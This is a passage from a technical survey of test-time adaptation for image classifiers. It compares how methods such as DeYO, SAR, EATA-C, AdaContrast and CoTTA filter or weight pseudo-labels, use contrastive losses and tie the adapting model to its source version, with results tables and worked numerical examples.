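Suppose one feature measures how much a bird is shaped like a waterbird and the other measures how much water is in the picture. In the stream, waterbirds average 0.6 higher than landbirds on shape but 0.4 lower on water, because many of the waterbirds stand on land. The model labels a landbird over a lake, with features of 0.1 and 0.9, as a waterbird. Multiplying its features by these differences and adding the results gives 0.06 − 0.36 = −0.30, so training on it does harm. For a real waterbird on land, with features of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is +0.50, so training on it helps. If the model weights both features equally, the two pictures get the same score and the same entropy, so no entropy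 limit can separate them.

DeYO separates such pictures by adding a second test. It cuts the picture into patches, shuffles them and checks how far the probability of the pseudo-label falls:

$$\text{PLPD}(x)=p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Shuffling destroys the shape of the object but keeps colours and textures. If the model labels a picture "waterbird" with a probability of 0.95 before shuffling and 0.90 afterwards, it probably based the label on the water. If the probability falls to 0.40, the label depended on the shape. DeYO trains only on samples with low entropy and a large enough fall, and it gives more weight to larger falls. This requires one more prediction per picture.

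The table shows the accuracy on Waterbirds and on the hardest group of ColoredMNIST. This is a two-class test with handwritten digits, in which colour is a misleading clue and random guessing scores 50%:

| Method | Waterbirds, all images | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 83.2% | 64.9% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% | 18.0% |
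| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% | 67.4% |

EATA's filter did no better than Tent on the worst group of Waterbirds, and both fell more than ten points below the source model. Average accuracy over all images hardly changed, so an operator who checked only the average would have missed the drop. On ImageNet-C, where the corruption has little to do with the background, DeYO was only slightly more accurate than EATA, at 48.6% to 47.8%.

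DeYO makes confident labels more reliable, but only where shape identifies the object. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues point out that in some datasets objects are identified by texture or fine detail, which survive DeYO's shuffling of image patches.

### Limiting the damage from wrong labels that pass

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed a ResNet-50 collapse during entropy minimisation on severely noisy images. As the model began to give every image the same label, the size of its gradients suddenly jumped and then fell to almost zero. With milder noise, the gradients stayed steady and the model kept working. Niu and colleagues concluded that a few samples with large gradients can make a model collapse.

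Dropping samples by gradient size would be the direct remedy, but the typical size differs between networks and between corruptions, so no single cut-off fits. Clipping large gradients failed for the same reason. A tight cap barely improved on the source model, and a loose one let the model collapse. Their method, SAR, therefore uses EATA's entropy limit, which removes some of the large gradients, and then makes the model less sensitive to the rest. It calculates the gradient of the entropy at slightly worse weights instead of at the current ones:

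$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla H(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla H(\theta)\rVert},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla H(\theta+\hat\epsilon)$$

The first step moves the weights a distance $\rho=0.05$ in the direction that raises the entropy fastest. The update then uses the gradient at that point. Over many batches, this steers the model towards regions where the loss is flat and one bad update changes its predictions less.

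SAR trains on a picture's label when the entropy of the prediction is low. But it resets the weights to their original values when a running average of the entropy over the stream becomes very small, because a collapsed model's predictions have almost no entropy.

Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on ImageNet-C streams in which the classes arrive one after another. Both networks have normalisation layers that do not depend on the batch. The table gives their accuracy:

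| Version | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Entropy minimisation on every image | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With the entropy limit | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With sharpness-aware updates as well | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With resets as well | 37.0% | 58.2% |

The entropy limit brought the ResNet-50's accuracy back to just above the source model's, and the sharpness-aware updates produced most of the gain over the source model. The resets mattered for the vision transformer on snow and frost, raising its accuracy on snow from 19.7% to 49.1%. The full method still failed on one kind of distortion, where the ResNet-50's accuracy was 9.2%, compared with 18.7% without adaptation.

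SAR reduces the harm from wrong confident labels but does not make confident labels more accurate. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes SAR's successor, which keeps the entropy limit and the sharpness-aware updates. The successor adds penalties on the network's features, computed with a stored bank of class prototypes, because the features can collapse as well as the predictions.

### How many samples remain

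A stricter filter should raise precision, the share of kept labels that are right, but lower coverage, the share of samples kept. Niu and colleagues tried entropy limits from 20% to 55% of the maximum, which correspond to top probabilities from about 0.86 down to 0.55 when the rest of the probability is spread evenly. Limits of 40% to 50% gave the best results. Lower limits left too few samples to learn from, and higher ones let in harmful samples.

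The share of images used for training varies widely between methods and networks. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran EATA on ImageNet-C, and it trained on 59% of the images with a ResNet-50 and 73% with a vision transformer. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues found that DeYO used about 14%, although 25% to 30% of the ImageNet-C images had low entropy.

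These figures give the number of right and wrong updates per 1,000 pictures. At 14% coverage and 65% precision, DeYO makes 91 right updates and 49 wrong ones. On PACS it makes 150 right and 130 wrong, so twice the coverage leaves a smaller surplus of right updates, 20 instead of 42. The count helps compare filters, but it does not predict whether adaptation helps. On the noisy images above, Tent trained on every label, and 716 of every 1,000 were wrong. It still cut the error to 71.6%, from 84.5% with new normalisation statistics alone. Wrong labels scattered over hundreds of classes partly cancel out, so they can do less harm than a few that share one cause, such as a misleading background.

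The training samples also need to cover all the classes. A single confidence threshold can exclude a class that the model finds hard, because few of its samples reach the threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Filtering for Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks the samples within each predicted class and keeps the same top percentage of each. A sample scores higher when more of its nearest neighbours share its label and when those neighbours are closer. This method keeps samples from every predicted class, but it needs the whole dataset at once. It also keeps the top percentage of samples labelled "car" even if most of them are trucks, and trucks in fog may score well because their nearest neighbours carry the same wrong label.

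Another objection to filters is that they discard the pictures the model could learn most from. A model that already labels clear trucks with certainty learns almost nothing from another clear truck, because the entropy gradient of a near-certain prediction is close to zero. The reason to adapt is that the model mislabels trucks in fog.

Nguyen Phuong and colleagues address this with DualTTA, which also trains on labels it classes as wrong. It makes two altered versions of each picture. One has shuffled patches, as in DeYO, which should lower the probability of a correct label. The other has random changes to the mean and spread of the signals in the network's early layers, which alter colour and contrast but not the object, so the probability of a correct label should stay about the same. DualTTA lowers the entropy of the model's prediction if a picture meets both expectations and raises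 it if the picture violates both. It still ignores pictures that meet only one.

Raising the entropy for the truck in fog that the model calls a car reverses the update Tent would make. The model becomes less sure of the wrong answer but does not learn that the vehicle is a truck rather than a bus. On all four datasets, DualTTA used more of the samples than DeYO and misused a much smaller fraction of them.

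### Whether the limit keeps its meaning

A filter that keeps the more confident half of each batch only requires that more confident labels are right more often. A filter that applies a fixed limit for weeks also requires the model's level of confidence to stay stable, so that a label with an entropy of 2 is as reliable next month as it is today. Entropy minimisation changes that level because it is designed to make predictions more certain.

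For example, take a model with 1,000 classes that gives its top class a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly. The entropy is 4.15, far above EATA's limit of 2.76. Training can lower the entropy simply by scaling up all the raw scores. If it raises them by 20%, the top probability rises to 0.80 and the entropy falls to 1.89. The label now meets the limit, although it is no more likely to be right.

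The filter can also let in a label that it rejected earlier. In the two-class example, the model gave the truck in fog a probability of 0.60 for car. With two classes, EATA's limit corresponds to a probability of about 0.92, so the filter rejects the picture. But updates on similar pictures labelled "car" widen the gap between the truck picture's two scores. Once the gap grows from 0.41 to about 2.45, the wrong label passes the filter and the model starts to train on it.

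Tan and colleagues measured how far a model's confidence drifts from its accuracy over one continuous pass of ImageNet-C. They used the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. An error of 14% means the model's confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average.

| Method | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, calibration error | Vision transformer, accuracy | Vision transformer, calibration error |
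|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17.9% | 12.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| New batch-normalisation statistics only | 33.7% | 2.7% | – | – |
| SAR | 44.0% | 10.3% | 58.2% | 9.3% |
| EATA | 48.4% | 14.3% | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 5.7% | 66.7% | 5.1% |

New statistics alone left the ResNet-50 well calibrated, but EATA's entropy training then raised its calibration error above the source model's. EATA was still much more accurate than the source model, so the drift does no visible harm on a stream of this length. However, because of the drift, EATA's limit admits a different mixture of labels at the end of the stream than at the start.

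Tan and colleagues propose EATA-C as a remedy. It keeps EATA's selection rule but replaces the entropy loss. For each selected picture, it makes a second prediction with some of the network's layers randomly switched off, and trains this smaller network to agree with the full one. It also lowers the entropy a little if the two networks choose the same class, and raises it if they disagree. EATA-C more than halved the calibration error and improved the accuracy on both networks.

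Low entropy at the end of a run is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on the same blurred images, one image at a time, with different random seeds. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but the accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached 34.6%, and the most accurate run had the second-highest entropy. The researchers therefore adapt several copies of the normalisation weights, push them to differ and average their predictions. This raised accuracy by one to four points in their harder tests.

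### What happens on long streams

Press and colleagues tested how much of EATA's stability comes from its filter by comparing it with ETA, which has the filter but not the penalty. On the middle difficulty of CCC, ETA averaged 1.1% accuracy and EATA 35.4%, against 17.3% for the source model. On a single pass of ImageNet-C, the penalty had seemed to hurt accuracy, since ETA scored 43.8% and EATA 41.8%. Tuning the method on this shorter stream would therefore have removed the penalty, which prevented the collapse on CCC.

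The penalty isn't always enough either. With a vision transformer, EATA was more accurate than the source model on a single pass of ImageNet-C (44.4% against 40.1%) but less accurate on the middle difficulty of CCC (38.5% against 42.0%). In the 20-pass test of Hoang and colleagues, EATA's error on ImageNet-C rose from 60.4% on the first pass to 99.0% on the last, against 82.0% for the source model. The class skew in that test distorts the batch statistics, which plausibly explains much of the difference from CCC.

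Researchers have since tried to replace the fixed limit with a reference that moves with the model. The simplest version, used by Chen and colleagues, ranks samples within each class, so a general rise in confidence leaves the order unchanged. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that any measure based only on the adapting model and the incoming data lacks a stable reference. Before deployment, they condense the training data into a few synthetic images per class. At each step, the current model processes these images again to produce an up-to-date typical example of each class in its own features. The method then estimates a new sample's uncertainty by comparing it with these examples, and gives uncertain samples less weight.

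*Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (Pandey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check to mark regions in images when both the classes and the conditions change. It accepts a pseudo-label only if the model is confident and the features lie close to the typical example of that class. Both methods are less likely to accept a wrong label than an entropy limit alone, but they need data from outside the stream. The method that uses synthetic images needs the original training data before deployment, and the segmentation method needs 5 to 30 labelled samples per class whenever the classes or the conditions change.

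## Contrastive objectives

Filters and balancing change which class labels a model trains on. A contrastive loss instead trains the model on which samples belong together. It acts on an image's features rather than on the class scores that the classifier, the network's last layer, computes from them.

### The loss and its two uses

Let $z_i$ be the features of sample $i$ and $z_p$ those of its partner, the sample it should resemble. The loss for sample $i$ is

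$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_a)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The sum runs over all other samples in the batch, including the partner. The temperature $\tau$ is often 0.1.

Suppose the road camera's picture of a truck in fog has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, 0.7 to a second truck and 0.3 to a bicycle. With $\tau = 0.1$, the partner's share of the sum is 73%, the second truck's 27% and the bicycle's 0.5%. The update pulls the picture towards its partner and pushes the others away in proportion to their shares, so nearly all of the push falls on the second truck. With $\tau = 0.5$, the shares are 46%, 37% and 17%, and the push is split more evenly between the second truck and the bicycle.

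In the simplest use, the partner is an altered version of the same picture, for example with a different crop and different colours. This needs no label, because the two versions certainly show the same vehicle. Errors can still enter through the samples that the loss pushes away. In a batch of 128 pictures from ten equally common classes, about 13 of the other 127 show the same class as any given picture. If nine in ten vehicles are trucks, the loss pushes each truck away from about 114 other trucks.

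The loss can also treat all samples with the same pseudo-label as partners, which builds one cluster per class. A wrong label then pulls different classes together, and a pair is correct only if both its labels are. With 20% random label noise, 64% of the pairs labelled "car" join two real cars. Cars are still the majority in the group, so its centre stays roughly where it should be. In the earlier example, where the model called every truck and bus a car, only a third of the pairs join vehicles of the same kind, and the loss merges three classes that the features might have kept apart. A sample of no known class, such as an electric scooter, forms only false pairs with real cars, and pairing by pseudo-label has performed worse on contaminated streams.

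### Why contrast might withstand wrong labels

Cross-entropy on a wrong label directly raises the score of the wrong class by changing classifier weights that all pictures share. A contrastive loss only trains the model to give certain samples similar features. It can leave the classifier unchanged, and when those samples are two versions of the same picture, it uses no class labels.

Results on ordinary label noise support this. Ghosh and Lan found in 2021 that a network trained with plain cross-entropy reached 42.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% random noise, but 82.9% if it was first pretrained by contrasting two views of each image. Pretraining helped less when the errors were between related classes. On CIFAR-100, it added about 40 points with 80% random noise, but only about 12 with 40% of the labels changed to a related class. The pretrained networks were also larger, so part of the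 gain may come from their size. Pretraining used no labels, but it took 1,000 passes over the data, which is not possible with a stream.

Sójka and colleagues tested a contrastive loss by itself on a deployed network, leaving the classifier unchanged. On one pass of ImageNet-C, the network reached 35.5% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the source model and about 31% from replacing only the batch-normalisation statistics. With an updating teacher, however, the method still failed on long streams.

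A loss that compares samples can also use the rest of the batch to correct a label. For image-and-caption models, *CLIPTTA* lists the captions predicted for the batch, one per picture, so a class predicted ten times appears ten times. It then minimises the entropy of each picture's match probabilities over this list. Suppose a picture of a truck gets probabilities of 0.40 for car, 0.38 for truck and 0.22 for bus, and is the only picture labelled "car" in a batch with ten labelled "truck" and five labelled "bus". A gradient step of size one on the scores raises the truck score by 0.079 and the car score by 0.012, which changes the label to "truck". Tent would raise the car score more than the truck score.

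The correction follows the majority of the labels, even when they are wrong. If the ten common labels were "car", the same step would change the label of a truck with 0.40 for truck and 0.38 for car to "car". With only two classes in the batch, the update always favours the picture's top class, as Tent does, but it shrinks as one class dominates the batch. For a picture with 0.6 for car and 0.4 for truck, it changes each score by 0.097 when the batch is evenly split and by 0.017 when 60 of 64 labels are "car". Tent changes each score by 0.097 in both cases. The smaller update slows a collapse but does not reverse it. The full method adds a memory of confident samples and a term that spreads predictions over the classes.

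### Features that move away from the classifier

Keeping the classifier fixed while the features change can lead to wrong labels. If every feature vector is rotated in the same way, all the cosine similarities stay the same, and so does the two-view loss. The classifier's scores change, however, because its weights have not rotated. The loss therefore does not keep a truck's features in the region that the classifier labels as trucks.

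*CTA* (Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a conflict between the contrastive task and the main one, which can make the features drift further under a severe shift. The paper's figures for TTT++, an earlier method that also learns from two altered versions of each image, fit this account. TTT++ raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 66.0% to 81.5%, but it did worse than the unadapted network on four corruptions that the network already handled well. On one kind of blur, its accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 90.9% for the unadapted network. Since TTT++ also trains its source model differently, adaptation may not explain the whole loss.

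Their own method, CTA, prepares the model before deployment. It trains one network on the labelled source data and a second, with two-view contrast, on the same images. It then freezes the first network and trains the second so that its features for each image match the first network's features for that image and differ from those for other images. This lets the first network's classifier use the second network's features. On the stream, the contrastive loss updates the second network while the classifier stays fixed. The matched features alone gave up to 71.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adaptation raised this to 87.4%, and accuracy was higher than the unadapted network's on all 15 corruptions. The method needs the source data, so it doesn't work for a model supplied without them.

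*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) compares features with the classifier's own class directions instead. Its main loss assigns a reliable feature to one class and separates it from the others. Removing this loss lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images by 14 points. A further loss protects classes that are temporarily absent from the stream. For example, when the stream contains only cars, it moves a stored truck example towards the method's target position for trucks. This loss contributed the least in the same test.

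### AdaContrast

*Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presented AdaContrast, a method that combines contrastive learning with pseudo-labels. It starts from two copies of the source model, a student and a slowly changing teacher, and makes one mildly altered and two strongly altered versions of each image.

1. The student computes features for the mild version and searches a memory of earlier samples for those with the most similar features. The average of their stored predictions gives the pseudo-label. If the truck in fog has three neighbours whose probabilities for truck are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the label becomes "truck", whatever the model said about the picture itself.
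2. The student processes one strong version and the teacher the other. The contrastive loss pulls the two together and pushes the student's features away from stored features, except those with the same pseudo-label.
3. Cross-entropy trains the student to predict the pseudo-label for a strong version. There is no confidence threshold.
4. A diversity term rewards the student for spreading its average prediction over the classes.

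In the second step, pseudo-labels only determine which samples the loss does not push apart. If a truck carries the label "car", the loss fails to separate it from cars and keeps pushing it away from other trucks, but never pairs it with a car. The cross-entropy in the third step still trains the classifier on the wrong label, so AdaContrast depends heavily on its neighbour vote. The vote corrects errors that are rare among similar pictures but repeats errors that the neighbours share.

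Both effects appear in the results on VisDA-C, the test with 12 kinds of object on which accuracy was so low for trucks and knives earlier. After 15 passes over the images, accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 43.8% to 86.8%. Accuracy on knives rose from 4.4% to 93.8%, but on trucks it rose only from 5.8% to 49.7%. When the model saw each image once, in a stream, the average was 78.7% and accuracy on trucks was 36.0%.

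Chen and colleagues also added the parts one by one, and repeated the VisDA-C runs with a learning rate ten times too high. The table gives accuracy. DomainNet-126 contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches of 126 classes:

| Version | DomainNet-126 | VisDA-C | VisDA-C, tenfold learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Pseudo-labels, renewed once per pass | 58.5% | 55.0% | 44.5% |
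| Labels from the neighbour vote, renewed every batch | 64.7% | 86.5% | 9.9% |
| With the contrastive loss as well | 67.9% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| Full method | 67.8% | 86.8% | 86.6% |

At the normal rate on VisDA-C, the vote produced the whole gain and contrast slightly lowered accuracy. At ten times that rate, accuracy with the vote alone ended near 8.3%, the level of random guessing. The cross-entropy loss looked normal throughout that run because the model was fitting its own wrong labels. Adding contrast prevented the collapse. Most of this protection did not depend on labels, since a version that also pushed apart samples of the same class still reached 81.5%. In these tests, contrast mainly protected the model against updates that were too fast.

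### Robust Mean Teacher

Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022), in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, use a contrastive objective to keep features near their original positions. Before deployment, they average the source model's features for each class into a prototype, which then stays fixed. They also train the student and teacher together for one pass over 50,000 source images.

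On the stream, the student learns to match the teacher's predictions on each image and on an altered version of it. The loss is symmetric cross-entropy, which is ordinary cross-entropy plus the same term with the two predictions swapped. If student and teacher both give "car" a probability of 0.8, ordinary cross-entropy has no gradient, but the symmetric version still raises the student's confidence. Döbler and colleagues consider this an advantage under small shifts, when predictions are right but less certain than before. It also strengthens errors that the student and teacher share.

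The contrastive loss pulls together an image, its altered version and the source prototype nearest to the image, and pushes them away from everything else in the batch. Unlike the plain two-view loss, it changes when all the features rotate together, because the prototypes stay fixed. Choosing the nearest prototype amounts to assigning a pseudo-label, so if a truck's features lie closest to the car prototype, the loss pulls them towards the cars. The method predicts by adding the student's and teacher's scores.

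The table gives errors on one continuous pass through the 15 corruptions:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.4% | 82.0% |
| New batch-normalisation statistics only | 20.4% | 35.4% | 68.6% |
| AdaContrast | 18.5% | 33.4% | 65.5% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 32.5% | 62.7% |
| Robust Mean Teacher | 14.5% | 29.0% | 59.8% |

Little of this lead came from the contrastive loss, which lowered the average error over five datasets from 40.2% to 39.5%. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with symmetric cross-entropy in a plain teacher-student setup lowered the error by 1.9 points, and the pass over source images lowered it by 0.8.

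Döbler and colleagues also ran a stream in which each corruption grew from mild to severe and then faded. On the most severely corrupted ImageNet-C images, their method's error fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. AdaContrast's error rose from 65.5% to 72.6%, which was worse than using new statistics alone, so its contrastive loss did not protect it on a longer stream.

### Contrast and cross-entropy on the same wrong labels

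All these methods differ in several parts at once, and their pseudo-labels change as they learn. *Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation* by Schlachter, Fuss and Yang (2025) isolates the effect of the loss by supplying pseudo-labels of a chosen accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 on the synthetic images of VisDA-C and adapted it in one pass over the real ones. In the partial-set case, the model knows 12 classes and only six occur. In the open-set case, it knows six and 12 occur, and it should answer "unknown" for the other six. The mixed case has six shared classes, three known classes that never occur and three unknown classes that do.

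To control how many images were labelled, they ranked the images by the entropy of the source model's predictions and kept those closest to either extreme. Very low entropy suggests a known class and very high entropy an unknown one. To control the accuracy of the labels, they gave correct labels to the clearest of the kept images and wrong labels to the rest. A wrong label was the most probable wrong class, or "unknown" if the model gave that class too little probability. This imitates real errors, which tend to occur on ambiguous images and between similar classes.

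They compared two ways of training on these labels. One pulls together samples with the same label and their class average, and adds an entropy term that separates known from unknown samples. The other is cross-entropy, with an even spread over the classes as the target for "unknown". The table shows accuracy for the partial-set case. For the open-set case it shows the harmonic mean of the accuracies on known and unknown classes, which is low if either is low. Each figure averages three runs:

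| Case and loss | Images used | 30% of labels right | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-set, contrast | 10% | 7.9 | 20.8 | 48.1 | 57.7 | 63.7 |
| Partial-set, contrast | all | 17.9 | 19.0 | 23.4 | 33.1 | 75.6 |
| Partial-set, cross-entropy | 10% | 0.6 | 4.7 | 31.0 | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| Partial-set, cross-entropy | all | 0.5 | 6.5 | 35.1 | 82.0 | 91.9 |
| Open-set, contrast | 10% | 12.0 | 28.5 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
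| Open-set, contrast | all | 45.5 | 56.3 | 64.1 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Open-set, cross-entropy | 10% | 3.8 | 6.8 | 26.5 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| Open-set, cross-entropy | all | 2.5 | 10.1 | 33.4 | 66.7 | 76.8 |

The unadapted model scored 17.1 in the partial-set case, 31.7 in the open-set case and 26.9 in the mixed case. Schlachter and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning beats the unadapted model once label accuracy reaches about 30%, provided that at least 40% of the images are used, while cross-entropy needs a label accuracy of about 70%. At 30% label accuracy, contrastive learning gained up to 14 points in the open-set case but 0.1 to 5 points in the partial-set case. At 70% label accuracy, cross-entropy beat the unadapted model in the open-set case only when at least 70% of the images were used, and then by less than two points.

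With perfect labels, cross-entropy scored higher than the contrastive objective in all three settings, by 91.9 to 75.6 in partial-set, 82.5 to 71.1 in mixed and 76.8 to 75.2 in open-set. The contrastive objective is therefore safer when many labels are wrong, but it limits performance when nearly all are right.

Schlachter and colleagues also conclude that accuracy matters more than quantity, so a few confident labels are generally better than many doubtful ones. Their tables support this for cross-entropy, which gained little from extra images and lost much from wrong labels. With a contrastive loss, the better choice depended on the case. In the partial-set case with 90% of labels right, training on a tenth of the images gave 57.7 and training on all of them gave 33.1. In the open-set case, training on all the images with only half the labels right gave 56.3, compared with 53.3 for the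 clearest tenth with 90% right. Using more images also helped in the mixed case, with 68.2 for all and 55.7 for a tenth at 90% accuracy. A strict filter can therefore make results worse when the loss is contrastive.

The model's option to answer "unknown" explains part of this pattern. That answer is always wrong in the partial-set case, and many of the simulated wrong labels were "unknown". When Schlachter and colleagues ruled out false "unknown" labels in one run, with half the labels right and all images in use, the score with the contrastive loss rose from 19.0 to 41.4. Cross-entropy improved only slightly with the same change. It had failed at low label accuracy because the model called nearly everything unknown. They suspect that conflicting labels make the model's predictions uncertain, and it answers "unknown" when their entropy exceeds a fixed limit. The 30% and 70% thresholds may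 therefore not apply to an ordinary classifier, which cannot answer "unknown".

The experiment also leaves out error accumulation, because the label accuracy stayed at its set value however the model changed, so one wrong label could not lead to another. The experiment measures how much fixed noise each loss tolerates during one pass.

### GMM-COMET

Results with labels that the model makes itself remain far below those with perfect labels. The best earlier method, from *Memory-Efficient Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation* (Schlachter, Wagner and Yang, 2024), scored 41.2, 59.9 and 60.3 in the partial-set, open-set and mixed cases. It describes each class by a Gaussian in the feature space, with a mean and a covariance matrix, and labels a new sample by the Gaussian that fits it best. The Gaussians use little memory to keep information from earlier batches.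 With 64 features and 12 classes they need about 50,000 numbers, while AdaContrast's largest memory on VisDA-C holds nearly 15 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, since AdaContrast lost less than a point with a memory of 2,048 samples.

The features of a real class may not form a single cloud, but a contrastive loss pushes them towards that shape, which suits labelling by class mean. Together, the loss and the labelling can also reinforce errors. If many trucks are labelled as cars, the mean of the car cloud moves towards the trucks, and the loss then pulls more trucks into the cloud.

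*GMM-COMET* (Schlachter and Yang, 2026) extended the method to streams with several successive shifts. A teacher now computes the features for the clouds, and its predictions determine how much each sample counts towards each class. A score measures how badly a sample fits the known classes. Samples with low scores get the label of the best-fitting cloud, and those with high scores are labelled "unknown". The method ignores those in between, about half the samples on the CIFAR sets. The contrastive loss pairs each sample with others that share its label and with the mean of its cloud. An entropy term trains the classifier, and two penalties keep the student's features close to those of the source model and the teacher.

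The tests used corrupted CIFAR images and successive picture styles, with the same three kinds of change in the classes. GMM-COMET was the only method to beat the source model in all 18 comparisons, though four rivals each failed in only one, always on CIFAR-10-C. Some of GMM-COMET's margins were thin. It reached 38.4% against the source model's 19.1% on CIFAR-100-C in the partial-set case, but only 47.2 against 46.8 on CIFAR-10-C in the mixed case, where the 2024 method scored 52.4. Schlachter and Yang chose the penalty weights and the type of score separately for each dataset, which an operator without labels could hardly do.

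The teacher helped on the 15 short corruptions of CIFAR-100-C. On the longer picture styles in the partial-set case, the model did better without the teacher, apparently because averaging slowed adaptation. Each stream ran only once, so the tests cannot show whether the method would keep working over many repetitions.

### Learning from a stream with no labelled start

All the models described so far began with a labelled source dataset. PCMC, the model in *Patch-Based Contrastive Learning and Memory Consolidation for Online Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Taylor, Vassiliades and Dovrolis, 2024), instead trains first on unlabelled images of ten classes, and then receives 30 more classes, two at a time.

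PCMC cuts each image into overlapping patches and learns their features with a two-view contrastive loss. While the stream runs, it assigns each patch to the nearest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is near enough. Clusters that gather enough patches enter a permanent memory. At intervals the model pauses, retrains its network on the stored patches for 300 passes with the same loss, and recomputes the clusters. PCMC uses labels only in evaluation, where 100 labelled images per class determine which clusters belong to which class.

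On 40 ImageNet classes, PCMC's accuracy averaged 56.6% over the stream, compared with 30.4% for SCALE, another contrastive method, using the same network. A version that stored whole images instead of patches but kept the pauses reached 51.6%, so the stored samples and repeated retraining probably account for most of the lead. Taylor and colleagues found that leaving out the pauses did more harm than changing their timing, and acknowledge that some forgetting remains. PCMC never trains on a class prediction, so it cannot reinforce a wrong class name. However, it needs labelled examples before it can name anything, and its pauses require time and storage that a road camera may not have.

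## Tying the model to its original version

The source model is the only version of the model that learned from true labels alone. Wrong pseudo-labels can degrade every later version but leave a saved copy of the source model unchanged. Several defences therefore keep the adapting model close to the source model. EATA does this with a weight penalty. Others average the model's weights over time, freeze one copy, occasionally reset the weights, or slow the updates when the model has moved too far.

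### The averaged teacher

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoTTA, which brought the averaged teacher into test-time adaptation. After each batch, the teacher's weights move only 0.1% of the way towards the student's, so one bad batch hardly affects the next labels. Unlike Tent, CoTTA updates all the weights, so it can learn more but can also go further wrong.

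CoTTA has two more safeguards. If the source model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher labels 32 altered versions of the image and averages the results to get the pseudo-label. After every update, CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the student's weights to their source values, so any given weight is reset about once in 1,000 updates.

Neither safeguard seems to do much on long streams. Sójka and colleagues compared 32 altered versions with a single one on streams of 20 passes. CoTTA's accuracy declined in much the same way with both, though it was higher with 32 versions on CIFAR-10-C. They also varied the share of weights that CoTTA restores. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was 52.8% with the usual 0.1% and 53.5% with no restoration. Restoring 10% of the weights raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 56.0% to 73.1%, but cut it to 29.0% on ImageNet-C. Choosing the best setting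 separately for each of four datasets raised average accuracy from 51.2% to 58.1%, but that choice requires true labels. When they picked the setting on ImageNet-C and used it everywhere, the average was 51.6%.

The averaged teacher itself has a limit that follows from its formula. The original weights make up a shrinking share of the teacher, and at a momentum $\beta$ of 0.999 only 0.7% is left after 5,000 updates. The rest comes from past versions of the student. Each of those is the source model plus all the steps the student had taken by then. In the notation used earlier, a step consists of $d_i$, which true labels would have produced, and $\epsilon_i$, the noise from wrong pseudo-labels. Putting these steps into the teacher's formula gives

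$$\theta^t_n = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\beta^{\,n-i+1}\right)(d_i+\epsilon_i)$$

The share of each student step that has reached the teacher starts at 0.1% and rises to 63% after 1,000 updates and 99.3% after 5,000. Averaging therefore delays each error but does not shrink it. Its main benefit is that if a later error points the opposite way, the two cancel before much of either has reached the teacher. Errors that all point the same way, such as trucks labelled as cars, add up in the teacher almost in full.

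The length of the delay depends on the rate of the stream. If the road camera takes one picture a second and its model trains in batches of 64, the model makes 5,000 updates in less than four days. Maharana and colleagues describe the averaged teacher as a source of stable pseudo-labels, but in this example that description is fair only for the first day.

### Freezing the teacher

Sójka and colleagues simply kept the teacher's weights fixed. The student still learns, because it and the teacher receive different versions of each picture. With CoTTA's consistency loss, the teacher labels an altered picture and the student learns to give the same answer for the original. With AdaContrast's contrastive loss, the student learns to match the teacher's features instead. The student's predictions are the final answers.

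The frozen teacher differs from the source model because it still computes new batch-normalisation statistics from the stream. Fixing the teacher's statistics as well lowered the average accuracy of frozen CoTTA over four datasets from 49.8% to 38.7%.

The table shows the student's accuracy when it trains with one loss and none of the usual safeguards:

| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
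|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | – | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Consistency | Updating | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
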